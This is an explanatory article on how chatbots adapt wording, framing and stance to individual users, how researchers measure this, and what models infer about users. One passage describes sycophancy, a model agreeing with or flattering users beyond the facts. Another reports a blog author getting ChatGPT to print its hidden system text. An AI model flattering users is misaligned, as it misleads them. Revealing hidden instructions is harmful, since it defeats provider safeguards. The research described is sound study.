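# How much chatbots adapt their wording and framing to individual users, and whether users notice

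## What it means for a chatbot to adapt to its user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. One model serves millions of people, but its vocabulary, manner, choice of facts and sometimes its conclusions can vary from user to user. Personalization is any change in a model's answer that comes from information about the particular user. It is called implicit personalization when the model uses a trait it has inferred from cues without being told.

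Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in identical words, whether rent control works. One has mentioned that she is sixteen and that her parents rent their flat. The other has mentioned that he manages apartment buildings and studied economics. The chatbot answers her in short sentences and everyday words, with a friendly remark about her question. It begins with tenants who can afford to stay in their homes and concludes that rent control is worthwhile on balance. It answers him without pleasantries and uses terms like "price ceiling" and "supply elasticity". This time it begins with landlords who take flats off the market and concludes that the policy does more harm than good.

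Four things differ between those answers:

- **Register** is the variety of language suited to a situation and audience, including vocabulary, sentence complexity and formality. His answer is technical and hers is plain.
- **Tone** is the attitude an answer conveys to the user, such as warm, blunt or condescending.
- **Framing** is the selection and emphasis of facts, considerations and comparisons. She reads first about tenants, he about supply.
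- **Stance** is the position an answer takes or implies. Hers favours rent control and his opposes it.

Register and tone are part of how a chatbot says something, while stance is part of what it says. Framing is harder to classify, because two answers about a policy can be entirely true and still give their readers different pictures of it. Few people would object to a chatbot using plainer words for a sixteen-year-old. More would object if it gave two users different verdicts on the same policy because of who they were.

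A chatbot that is equally cheerful with every user has a personality, but it is not adapting to them. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, from the US policy group Future of Privacy Forum, defines personality as human-like traits, such as friendliness or humour, which a system can have without any data about its user. Personalization depends on the user's preferences, behaviour, history or context.

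### Adapting to the message and adapting to the person

A chatbot can adapt to the message or to the person who sent it. When it adapts to the message, someone who types six words without punctuation may get a two-line reply and someone who writes three careful paragraphs may get a long one, but anyone who sent the same message would get much the same reply. One common form of this is accommodation, also called convergence, in which a speaker's language becomes more like their conversation partner's. When a chatbot adapts to the person, the same message gets a different reply depending on who sent it, as in the rent control example.

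In practice, adapting to a user is hard to separate from responding to a message, because messages carry clues about who wrote them. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, for whom a football is brown, while "colour" suggests a British user, for whom it is black and white. A reply that ignored the spelling would mention both balls.

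Jin and colleagues turn this into a definition. The model receives a text, takes a meaning from it, and may also infer a background *B* for the user. Its answer is *Y*. Implicit personalization exists if, for at least two backgrounds *b₀* and *b₁*,

P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b₀*)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b₁*)).

The "do" means that the researcher sets the background from outside without changing the question's meaning. The formula compares whole distributions of answers because a model can give different answers to the same question.

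Jin and colleagues could not directly set what a model infers about the user, so they rewrote each question in the style of another group, kept the meaning constant, and compared the paired answers. Their causal diagram assumes that wording affects the answer only through the question's meaning and the background the model infers. But if a model merely echoes the style of a question, without inferring anything about who wrote it, the answers will still differ and the test will count the difference as personalization. A design that keeps the question identical and changes only the information the model is given about the user avoids this problem.

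### How information about the user reaches the model

A model answers from its context window, the block of text it receives each time it replies. According to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of privacy in chatbots, that block combines the user's prompt, the provider's own instructions, the current chat and whatever the product's memory contributes. Memory here means a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. For ChatGPT the channels look roughly like this:

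| Channel | What it carries | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The request, plus clues in spelling, vocabulary and mistakes | The text, though not what the model infers from it |
| Earlier turns | Everything both sides have written in the chat | All of it |
| Custom instructions | The user's directions on what to know and how to respond | All of it |
| Saved memories | Details the user asked the chatbot to keep, or that it chose to keep | A list, with the option to delete items |
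| Past chats | Preferences and facts drawn from old conversations | A summary, which may be incomplete |
| Files and connected apps | Stored documents, email | The originals, and sometimes a note that one contributed |
| Account data | Name, plan, device, country, local time | The account name; little else |

Much of what users reveal to chatbots about themselves is incidental. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a set of simulated conversations for testing personalization, starts from the premise that users rarely tell a chatbot who they are or what they like, but reveal their preferences while asking it to write emails or translate text. The chatbot's memory can then store these preferences without the user requesting it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, distinguishes memories that users explicitly request from those the model infers. It also notes that OpenAI's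 rules bar the system from storing sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asks.

Users can now inspect more of what a chatbot remembers about them. In April 2026, *Tracking Conversations* listed viewing and selective deletion as controls for saved memories, but not for what the chatbot had gathered from past chats. In June, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a memory system that works through old conversations in the background, along with a page where users can read and correct a summary of the result. But OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the summary may omit details, and that the "Sources" shown under a personalized answer may not include every factor that shaped it.

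Account data is the most obscure channel. In May 2025, *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described getting ChatGPT to print the hidden text at the start of its conversations. That text included the account's age, the subscription plan, the type of device, the country, the local hour, the average length of the user's messages and whether the screen was in dark mode. The author checked only two accounts, warned that the model might have made up some details, and was looking at an older memory system. The post shows that a model can have information about a user that the user never typed, but it doesn't show that this information changed any answer.

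Products also differ in how openly they fetch what they remember. The programmer Simon Willison found in 2025 that Claude showed users on screen when it searched their past chats. According to Willison, ChatGPT automatically added details of previous conversations to the start of every new one.

### Why models adapt

Some adaptation happens without anyone deciding on it. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict each word from the words before it, and in human writing a formal letter tends to get a formal reply. The user's style and self-description, like everything else in the context, therefore affect which words the model is likely to produce next.

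Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, offer evidence that training on text prediction alone is enough to make a model match a speaker's style. They had sixteen models take over one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues, then measured how closely each reply matched the style of the turn before it. Models trained only on text prediction generally matched more closely than those further trained to follow instructions, although the instruction-trained models repeated more proper nouns. Blevins and colleagues suggest that prediction rewards fitting the surrounding text, while the later training encourages a model to add something new. Even so, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT matches its users' style more than people match each other's.

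In later training, developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. If raters like answers that suit the person asking, the model learns to suit people. If raters like answers that agree with them, it can also learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts warrant. Jin and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of implicit personalization. This training could therefore make a model mimic a user's style less but agree with the user more, so a finding about register should not be treated as a finding about stance.

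Companies also build personalization deliberately. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in April 2024, let it draw on past chats a year later, and replaced the system with a more capable one in June 2026. Its announcement shows answers to the same request with and without memory, which differ in their recommendations as well as their wording. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory proposes Marina Bay, Chinatown and the hawker centres. With memory of a user who photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating, it builds a day around the wildlife parks and puts the hawker centres last.

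OpenAI describes an evaluation made of similar examples that rewards the model for correctly using what it remembers about the user. This is a reasonable test of memory, but it doesn't measure whether the general answer would have served the user better. In the Singapore example, the general answer covered parts of the city that the traveller was advised to skip in the personal one.

### How people adapt to each other

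Linguists studied how people adapt their speech long before chatbots existed. Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, argued that a speaker's style is essentially a response to an audience. The idea grew out of his work on radio news in Auckland, where two stations shared newsreaders and studios but had different listeners. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell recounts recording four newsreaders on both stations and counting how often they pronounced the *t* in words like "writer" so that it sounded like "rider". All four shifted considerably and consistently between stations. The institution, mix of topics and studio stayed the same, so the audience was the only plausible explanation. The sociolinguist Nikolas Coupland later objected that this is argument by elimination, and that something other than the audience might have differed. Tests on chatbots use the same logic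 with more control, because a researcher can choose exactly what information the model gets about its audience.

The social psychologist Howard Giles developed a parallel account, now called communication accommodation theory, which adds speakers' motives and listeners' reactions. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) write in *Communication Accommodation Theory* that people who want to reduce social distance tend to make their speech more like the other person's. Well-judged adjustments improve rapport and understanding, and badly judged ones harm them. Speakers can also over-accommodate, or adjust more than the listener wants, and Bell notes that listeners may find this patronizing or ingratiating.

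The theory applies only in part to chatbots. It explains adjustment by what speakers want, but Blevins and colleagues suspect that very different mechanisms are at work in models. It is more useful for explaining how users respond, since they are still people, though they may respond differently to machines than to each other. Giles and Gardikiotis cite an experiment in which people rated social robots that over-accommodated more favourably than robots that adjusted too little, perhaps because the excess implied effort.

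The best-known human case of over-accommodation is elderspeak, the simplified speech that people use with older people. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) lists its usual features: slow delivery, exaggerated intonation, short words and sentences, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". Speakers mostly mean well, and *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* (2026) reports that they sometimes use it unconsciously. In several of the studies García reviews, older people called it patronizing, disrespectful and controlling. One of these studies found that it doubled the likelihood that people with dementia would resist care.

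Yet shorter and simpler sentences can help older listeners follow directions, and repetition can help them understand. García argues that listeners feel insulted by the combination of features, above all when simple sentences come with exaggerated intonation, which they take as a judgement on their competence. A chatbot's written reply has no intonation, so it may avoid some of this effect, but it can still contain the endearments and the "we".

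### Change, perception and benefit

Whether a chatbot changes its output, whether the user notices the change, and whether the user is better off are separate questions. For example, a patient addressed in elderspeak, the simplified speech some people use with older adults, may notice it, dislike it and still understand the instructions better because of it.

Finding out whether a chatbot's output changes between users requires comparing their answers and showing that they differ by more than chance. Users can't easily do this because they see only their own answer. The sixteen-year-old in the rent control example never reads the property manager's answer, and her own may not look unusual. Some adaptation is easy to see. In another of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT begins its advice on underwater flash equipment by naming the camera and housing the user already owns. A reordered list of arguments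 has no such visible sign, so the changes users notice may not be the ones that matter most.

Whether adaptation is beneficial depends on the case and on whose benefit counts. Jin and colleagues judge it good for users when a model answers the football question to suit their variety of English, and bad for them when it gives people from different socioeconomic backgrounds answers of unequal educational value. Their hardest case is a user who believes misinformation and gets a reply that matches that belief. That user may be entirely satisfied, so satisfaction alone is a poor measure of whether the adaptation helped.

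## How adaptation is measured in text

Researchers test whether a chatbot adapts by turning its answers into numbers and checking whether the numbers differ by more than chance. They measure adaptation to the message by comparing each reply with the message it answers, and adaptation to the person by comparing the replies different users get to the same question. Most tools for comparing a reply with a message come from research on human conversation, and researchers have since found serious faults in several of them.

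### Readability and vocabulary

Readability formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs to follow a text. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, one of the most common, uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

An answer averaging 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.6, roughly right for an eleven-year-old. An answer averaging 22 words and 1.7 syllables has a grade of about 13, the first year of university. The formula is easy to apply to thousands of answers, but word and sentence length are only a rough guide to difficulty. "Price floor" has fewer syllables than "grandmother" but means little to someone who hasn't studied economics.

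Some essay questions used by Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rewrite 518 questions from standard American English into African American English and into the English of second-language learners. The standard versions averaged 20.1 words per sentence, and the African American English versions averaged 23.0. On sentence length alone, the formula would rate the African American English versions more than a grade harder, though they were supposed to have the same meaning as the standard ones.

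Lexical diversity measures how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest measure is the number of different words. The African American English questions averaged 74.7, 16% more than the 64.2 in the other questions, but they were also longer. As a share of total words, the figures are nearly equal, at 66% and 67%. This ratio is also affected by length, because it falls as words recur in a longer text. A two-paragraph answer will usually have a higher ratio than a two-page answer by the same writer, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal length.

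### Matching the user's style

Measures of accommodation mostly rely on function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "not" and "some". People use them whatever the subject and rarely choose them consciously, so they indicate style better than nouns do. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) counted 451 of them in nine families, including articles, prepositions, negations and quantifiers.

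Language style matching compares how often two writers use one family. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of each writer's words that belong to it, the score is

1 − |*p₁* − *p₂*| / (*p₁* + *p₂*).

Suppose articles make up 8% of a user's words and 6% of the chatbot's. The score is 1 − 0.02/0.14, or about 0.86. Equal rates give a score of 1, and the score is 0 if only one of the two uses articles. Researchers often add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when neither does.

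Two speakers can get a high score without either one adapting. A chatbot that used articles for 6% of its words with everybody would still score 0.86 with this user. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, reviewed 25 such measures and found that most capture only how similar two speakers are. Fewer capture whether one speaker's use of a feature rises and falls with the other's. Only three could detect two speakers growing more alike during a conversation, which is closer to what people usually mean by adapting.

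Style matching is also unreliable on short texts. If a chatbot's long-run rate of articles is exactly the user's 8%, its true matching score for articles is 1. But a five-word reply will probably contain either no article, which gives a score of 0, or one article, which is a rate of 20% and gives 0.57. Litterer and colleagues cite evidence that scores for turns with about the same real degree of matching can differ by up to 0.15 because of length alone.

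Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used a different measure, which asks whether a feature in one turn triggers the same feature in the reply:

convergence = P(reply has the feature | user's turn has it) − P(reply has the feature).

In a set of 200 exchanges, for example, 100 of the chatbot's replies might contain a quantifier, a rate of 0.50. If the user's turn contained a quantifier in 80 of those exchanges, and 56 of the 80 replies did too, the rate for those replies is 0.70. Convergence is the difference between the two rates, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A score of zero means that the user's wording made no difference, and a negative score means that the chatbot was less likely to use a quantifier when the user had used one.

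The subtraction removes the chatbot's general habits, which style matching does not remove. The formula is deliberately one-sided. If the user writes "What?" and the reply contains an article, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee don't count that as a failure to match, because a one-word question has no room for an article. The formula also treats the two speakers separately, so researchers can distinguish how much the chatbot follows the user from how much the user follows the chatbot.

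Its weakness is that scores are hard to compare across features or speakers. Noble (2018) makes this point in seminar slides, and adds that the formula is sensitive to the length of turns. In the example above, if the chatbot behaves exactly as before but the user now puts a quantifier in nine turns out of ten, the chatbot's overall rate rises to 0.67 and convergence drops from 0.20 to 0.03. Long replies cause a similar problem. If 98% of a chatbot's replies contain an article because they run to several paragraphs, its convergence on articles can't exceed 0.02. Chatbots usually write much more than their users do, so comparing the two sides needs particular care.

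The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee applied their formula to about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts and found convergence in all nine families. Blevins and colleagues applied style matching to 1,000 conversations from the same collection. Auxiliary verbs were the only family in which the scripted replies matched the preceding line better than randomly chosen lines did. The smaller sample may explain part of the gap, but the two measures also capture different things.

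### The trouble with length

Longer messages tend to get longer replies, and longer texts are more likely to contain any given feature, so length alone can make replies appear to match the style of the messages they answer. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015) point out in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* that this apparent matching would occur even for words whose second letter is "r".

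They tested the idea on 51,498 turns from US Supreme Court hearings and more than 30,000 from discussions between Wikipedia editors. They measured how much the presence of a function word in one turn helps to predict its presence in the next, then repeated the calculation while holding the length of the reply constant. In the court data, the apparent matching on articles fell by a factor of nearly five, and matching on five of the eight families of function words dropped practically to zero in one direction between judges and lawyers. Some matching survived, notably on personal pronouns. Xu, Cole and Reitter also found that a well-known effect, in which people match the style of those with more power, vanished or reversed once they controlled for features such as length.

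Turns and replies can also appear matched in length when nobody is responding to anybody's length. Some subjects can lead to short remarks and others to long ones, so a researcher who pools conversations will see matching either way. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffled the replies within each conversation, which keeps the subject but breaks the link between a turn and its reply. The association weakened significantly, so people were responding to the length of the previous turn. A chatbot that gives short answers to short questions is likewise adapting to the message, but researchers who don't control for length may count this one adaptation again under every category of function words.

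### Comparing what answers contain

Style measures don't capture framing or stance. Embedding similarity is one general way to compare the content of two answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Litterer and colleagues note that such measures capture a broad, non-specific aspect of language. Low similarity shows that two answers differ, but not whether they differ in vocabulary, facts or length. Answers that disagree can also score as similar, since two essays on rent control may share most of their terms and examples but reach opposite conclusions.

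Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a left-right scale of slant from the sources that AI models cited when answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. He took the first three articles cited in each answer, subtracted the number from left-leaning publishers from the number from right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles. An answer citing two right-leaning articles and one left-leaning article scores +0.33. Scoring an answer this way requires no judgement about its wording, which makes the method easy to reproduce, but the score is the same whether the answer relies on an article or cites it to rebut it.

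Other researchers use judges to rate the text itself. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Such a rating can capture emphasis that a count of sources would miss. But it reduces each answer to one number, so an answer might score 0 because it avoids the dispute or because it makes a strong case for each side.

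Recommendations are simpler, because researchers can count them. In a study where people put set questions to their own chatbots, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, counted how often each item, such as a film or a haircut, went to men and to women, and to Black and white users. They converted the counts to shares and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between two groups. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares and *M* is their average, the distance is

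√( ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) over all the items. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the groups have no item in common. If a chatbot had only two cuisines to offer, and 60% of men's recommendations but 40% of women's were Italian, the distance would be 0.17.

Whether 0.17 is large depends on how many people took part, since two small groups will differ a little even if the chatbot treats them alike. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the labels "man" and "woman" among the participants, recalculating the distance, and repeating this many times (10,000 in this study). If 100 of the 10,000 shuffles produce a distance of 0.17 or more, chance would give such a result about 1% of the time. The test can show that the groups got different items, but not which group did better. It also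 doesn't detect differences in how the chatbot described items that both groups received.

### Baseline variation

A chatbot will usually answer the same question differently each time, because the model picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Baseline variation is the size of this chance difference. To show personalization, a researcher has to find that personalized answers differ from unpersonalized ones more than unpersonalized answers differ from each other.

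Suppose four users each ask a political question three times, twice with memory off and once with memory on, and a judge rates each answer on the scale from −3 to +3.

| User | Memory off, first answer | Memory off, second answer | Memory on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Democrat | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben, Democrat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla, Republican | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev, Republican | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two answers with memory off differ by 0, 1, 0 and 1 points, an average of 0.5. The answer with memory on differs from those two by an average of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 points, or 0.75 overall. Only the excess of 0.25 is evidence of personalization. A researcher who compared just one answer with memory and one without for each user would have found a gap of about 0.75 on average, and might have attributed all of it to memory.

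The direction of the changes has to be calculated separately. Compared with the average of their two unpersonalized answers, Anna's and Ben's answers moved toward the Democrats by 1 and 0.5 points, and Carla's and Dev's moved toward the Republicans by the same amounts. The average change in slant is therefore zero, so an audit that reported only the average would not show that every answer moved toward the user's own party. Four users are also too few to rule out chance. If the direction of each change were random, all four answers would move toward the user's party one time in sixteen.

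For this reason, CITP asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and memory ten times, producing 3,000 answers. He paired each answer that used a memory with one that did not, keeping the model, question and order of search results the same. He then randomly swapped the memory and no-memory labels within pairs 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one he observed.

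Hagar also tested whether adding any text at all would change the answer. For this he used a placebo memory, which stated only that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect on average, so the effects of the other memories probably came from their content.

Without a baseline, researchers can mistake randomness for personalization. To estimate how much chatbots tailor their recommendations to individuals, Wang and colleagues found the five most common recommendations in each category, averaged the shares of users who received them, and subtracted the result from 1. If the top five films reached 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of users, the score would be 30%. But a chatbot that picked films at random from a long list would score higher, even if it knew nothing about its users. Repeating the question in the same account would show how much of the score was due to chance.

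### Estimating the effect of an inferred trait

Hagar could write "The user identifies as a Republican" into a model's memory, but a researcher studying a trait the model has inferred has no such sentence to change. Jin and colleagues represent the problem as a diamond-shaped diagram. The user's text, *X*, leads to two things inside the model: the question's meaning, *S*, and the user's inferred background, *B*. Both affect the answer, *Y*. Implicit personalization is the effect of *B* on *Y*.

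Since Jin and colleagues could not set *B* directly, they changed the cues from which the model would infer it. They call this method indirect intervention:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
2. Take a question written in the style of the first.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the second without changing its meaning.
4. Give both versions to the model and collect the answers.
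5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with many questions, to build up a sample of paired answers.

When answers can be scored as numbers, such as grades for essays, the researcher subtracts one score from the other in each pair and averages the differences. A permutation test then reverses the sign of each difference at random, many times, to show what averages chance would produce.

Jin and colleagues can't subtract one free-text answer from another, so they rate the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1 and test whether the typical pair falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and 60 of 100 pairs fall below it. If each pair were equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, 60 or more would fall below it only 2.8% of the time. The result depends on the choice of threshold. In their test of American and British wording, average similarity was between 0.83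 and 0.85 for all seven models, and all seven counted as personalizing. If two answers to an identically worded question were also about 0.85 similar, those scores would not be evidence of personalization.

The method also depends on the rewritten prompts keeping their original meaning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may sometimes change it, and one of their examples appears to show this. The standard English prompt includes a request for "specific reasons" for agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, while the African American English version ends with "Why you say that?" An essay written for the second prompt might be less thorough because the prompt called for less, but researchers using this method would attribute the difference to the user's background.

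Other errors make the effect look too small. Jin and colleagues expect this to happen when the model doesn't infer the background the researcher had in mind, for instance when it takes British spelling as a sign that the user is Australian. They also distinguish what a model does from what it can do, since it might recognize a user's background without acting on it. Finding no difference between answers therefore doesn't show that the model inferred nothing.

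Hagar's experiment includes a compromise between stating a trait and hinting at it. Two of his memories gave only the user's occupation, college professor or real estate broker, because in the United States professors lean strongly Democratic and brokers Republican. The question stays the same, which avoids the problems of rewriting it, and the model still has to infer the user's politics. But an occupation might affect an answer for reasons unrelated to politics.

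### Other sources of false results

Length and subject matter are confounds, meaning they vary along with the trait under study and could explain the result instead. Doctors ask chatbots about medicine more than most people do, so in a collection of real conversations they'll get more technical answers even from a chatbot that ignores who they are. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for a related effect by comparing each turn with a later reply in the same conversation instead of the immediate one. The subject was probably still the same, but the matching was weaker in every family of words, so subject alone couldn't explain the matching.

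Asking everyone the same question removes this problem from the prompt but not from the memory. Hagar's memory of a user who distrusts the mainstream media also records that the user is developing a theory about the integrity of the 2026 election. A change in the answers could come from the distrust, the theory or both. The houseplant comparison can't separate the two because it has nothing to do with elections. A memory that the user is interested in election security, with no mention of distrust, would be a better comparison.

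A chatbot and a user may share nouns simply because they are discussing the same subject. A reply to someone who asks how to delete a file will contain "file", which is hardly a sign that the chatbot has adopted their style. Blevins and colleagues tried to limit this problem by counting only common nouns with at least one synonym in a standard dictionary database, so that each use would reflect some choice. But a listed synonym isn't always a real alternative, and a programmer who asks about a "function" would be confused by a reply about a "purpose". Blevins and colleagues found far higher convergence on nouns than on function words, but they acknowledge that the subjects in a collection could skew the noun scores. They also compared the chatbot's reply with what a person wrote at the same point in the same conversation, which is a better check because that person had the same subject to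 discuss.

Running many tests also produces false positives. Wang and colleagues registered 22 hypotheses in advance for each chatbot. If none were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 68%. Researchers use several corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of tests. Jin and colleagues used it for their three varieties of English, which make three pairs and a threshold of 1.7%.
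- **Holm** applies that strict threshold to the strongest result and a slightly looser one to each result after it. Hagar used it for seven main comparisons.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. It is more lenient, and Wang and colleagues used it for their 22 hypotheses.

Even with a correction, the result depends on how researchers combine the tests. Jin and colleagues state that a model shows implicit personalization if any of its three comparisons has a p-value below 1.7%. Six of the seven models in their essay test would qualify by that rule, but they count only Alpaca, an early open model that had the largest gaps in essay scores.

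Many of these measurements now depend on AI judges. Researchers can at least hide from a judge which answer used information about the user. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use memory, provides a rare test of whether this matters. Removing the labels and shuffling the order of 200 pairs of answers left 95% of the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts unchanged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 out of a possible 1. Of the ten verdicts that changed, five went from pass to fail and five from fail to pass.

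That result suggests the judge was not favouring answers because of their labels, but it doesn't show that people would have reached the same verdicts. Agreement between two AI judges doesn't show this either, because both may have learned the same idea of what a neutral or helpful answer looks like. Having people rate a sample of the same answers would test it directly. For ratings of slant, the raters should include supporters of both sides, since they may disagree about what counts as neutral. Relying on a model is less risky for simpler tasks. Wang and colleagues had one extract the recommended items from each chatbot's answer and merge duplicates, then checked its output by hand and corrected the errors they found.

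## What models infer about the person they are talking to

The sixteen-year-old in the rent control example tells the chatbot her age. If a user only asks for help with school exams, the model has to infer their age to adapt to it. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, describe an everyday sign that models make such inferences. Portuguese adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, so a chatbot describing its user has to choose one. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine forms.

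The switch could have come from the model's estimate that the user was a woman, or from an association between the word "dress" and feminine word forms. Both would produce the same text, so researchers look inside the model to determine which one caused the switch.

### Reading traits from a model's activations

As a model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use to work out the next word. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Researchers collect conversations in which they know the user's trait, record the activations *h*, and fit a weight *w* for each one, so that the score

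*w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*

is positive for wealthy users, for example, and negative for poor ones. With only two activations, 0.8 and −0.2, weights of 2 and 1, and a constant *b* of zero, the score is 1.4 and the probe's answer is "wealthy". A small open model has about 4,000 activations per layer for each word or word fragment. The researchers then test the probe on conversations it has not seen.

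Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the trait by itself from traces of the user's words. A weighted sum can succeed only if the model has already put the information in an accessible form.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to chatbots' estimates of their users, in a prototype called TalkTuner. The researchers trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. To get conversations with users whose traits were known, they had GPT-4 play the users. Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the project, report that the socioeconomic probe distinguished upper from lower status with 97% accuracy, and that the approach also worked for the other three traits.

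Those conversations were synthetic, and GPT-4 conveyed many of the traits through stereotypes. The 97% therefore partly measures how well one model's activations reflect stereotypes of rich or poor people in another model's text.

To check whether the probe was responding only to mentions of expensive things, the team compared its output for "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison with brands from Kia up to more expensive makes. Both sentences name the same car, but only the first is evidence of the user's wealth. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that the probe was picking up attributes of the user and not only of the words.

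TalkTuner displayed the four estimates beside the chat as it went on and let users change them. Many of the 19 people who tried it were surprised that a chatbot might have such a model of them. Five felt some discomfort, and some grew more distrustful. Participants also enjoyed testing the system and found their own examples of bias. One said that if the estimate was always there, they would rather see and adjust it. Another worried that the chatbot knew far more than the dashboard showed. The study was small and its participants were reacting to a display of the estimates, so it provides little evidence about whether people can detect adaptation from the answers alone. Their surprise does suggest that they hadn't been aware of it before.

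### Stereotypes and stated identities

Because GPT-4's conversations mixed stated traits with stereotypes, they couldn't show which cues a model was using. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated the two by building 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user gave an introduction that either stated a trait or didn't, then spent six turns discussing foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" category for users who hadn't stated a trait.

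When users stated no race but mentioned things like miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2, a Google model, classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. When asked to write a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating a trait reduced the effect of stereotypes but didn't always remove it. If a user said he was a man and then talked about clothing design, a model could still come to represent him as a woman. Llama's probe misidentified the user's gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where stereotypes clashed with the stated gender. Some of these errors may come from the probes, which were trained on short introductions but had to classify much longer conversations. Gemma's probe gave increasingly random predictions even on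 neutral topics. But Gemma's answers also changed, which a faulty probe can't explain. When questions depended on gender, between 8% and 26% more of the answers mentioned the stereotyped gender.

Users would not have discovered this by asking. When users who had stated no trait asked directly, for example, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

### How accurate the inferences are

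Results are more mixed on text written by real people. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether forum users were Republicans or Democrats, based on their posts. They used 3,511 people from Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users labelled by the partisan forum where their comments were well received. They report F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

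GPT-4o scored 0.65 from a single Debate.org argument, which is not much better than guessing. Its results improved when the researchers combined its guesses about each person and kept only the most confident ones, which raised the score on Reddit posts outside politics from 0.61 to 0.80. On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.74) were almost as revealing as arguments about politics (0.75), while arguments about sport and music revealed less. The models were also more confident about texts with cultural references that have become politicized, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

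These were favourable conditions. Everyone in the sample was a partisan, there were only two possible answers, and the researchers told the model to guess. People on forums also tend to argue for their opinions, whereas people using a chatbot often just want something done.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues ran a harder test on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 actual chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described themselves in a survey. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, one conversation at a time and asked it to pick the user's group for each of seven traits. The scores below are roughly the percentage of correct guesses.

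| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple strategy only on English proficiency and gender. It guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often. Probes on two smaller models generally did better than chance but still performed poorly.

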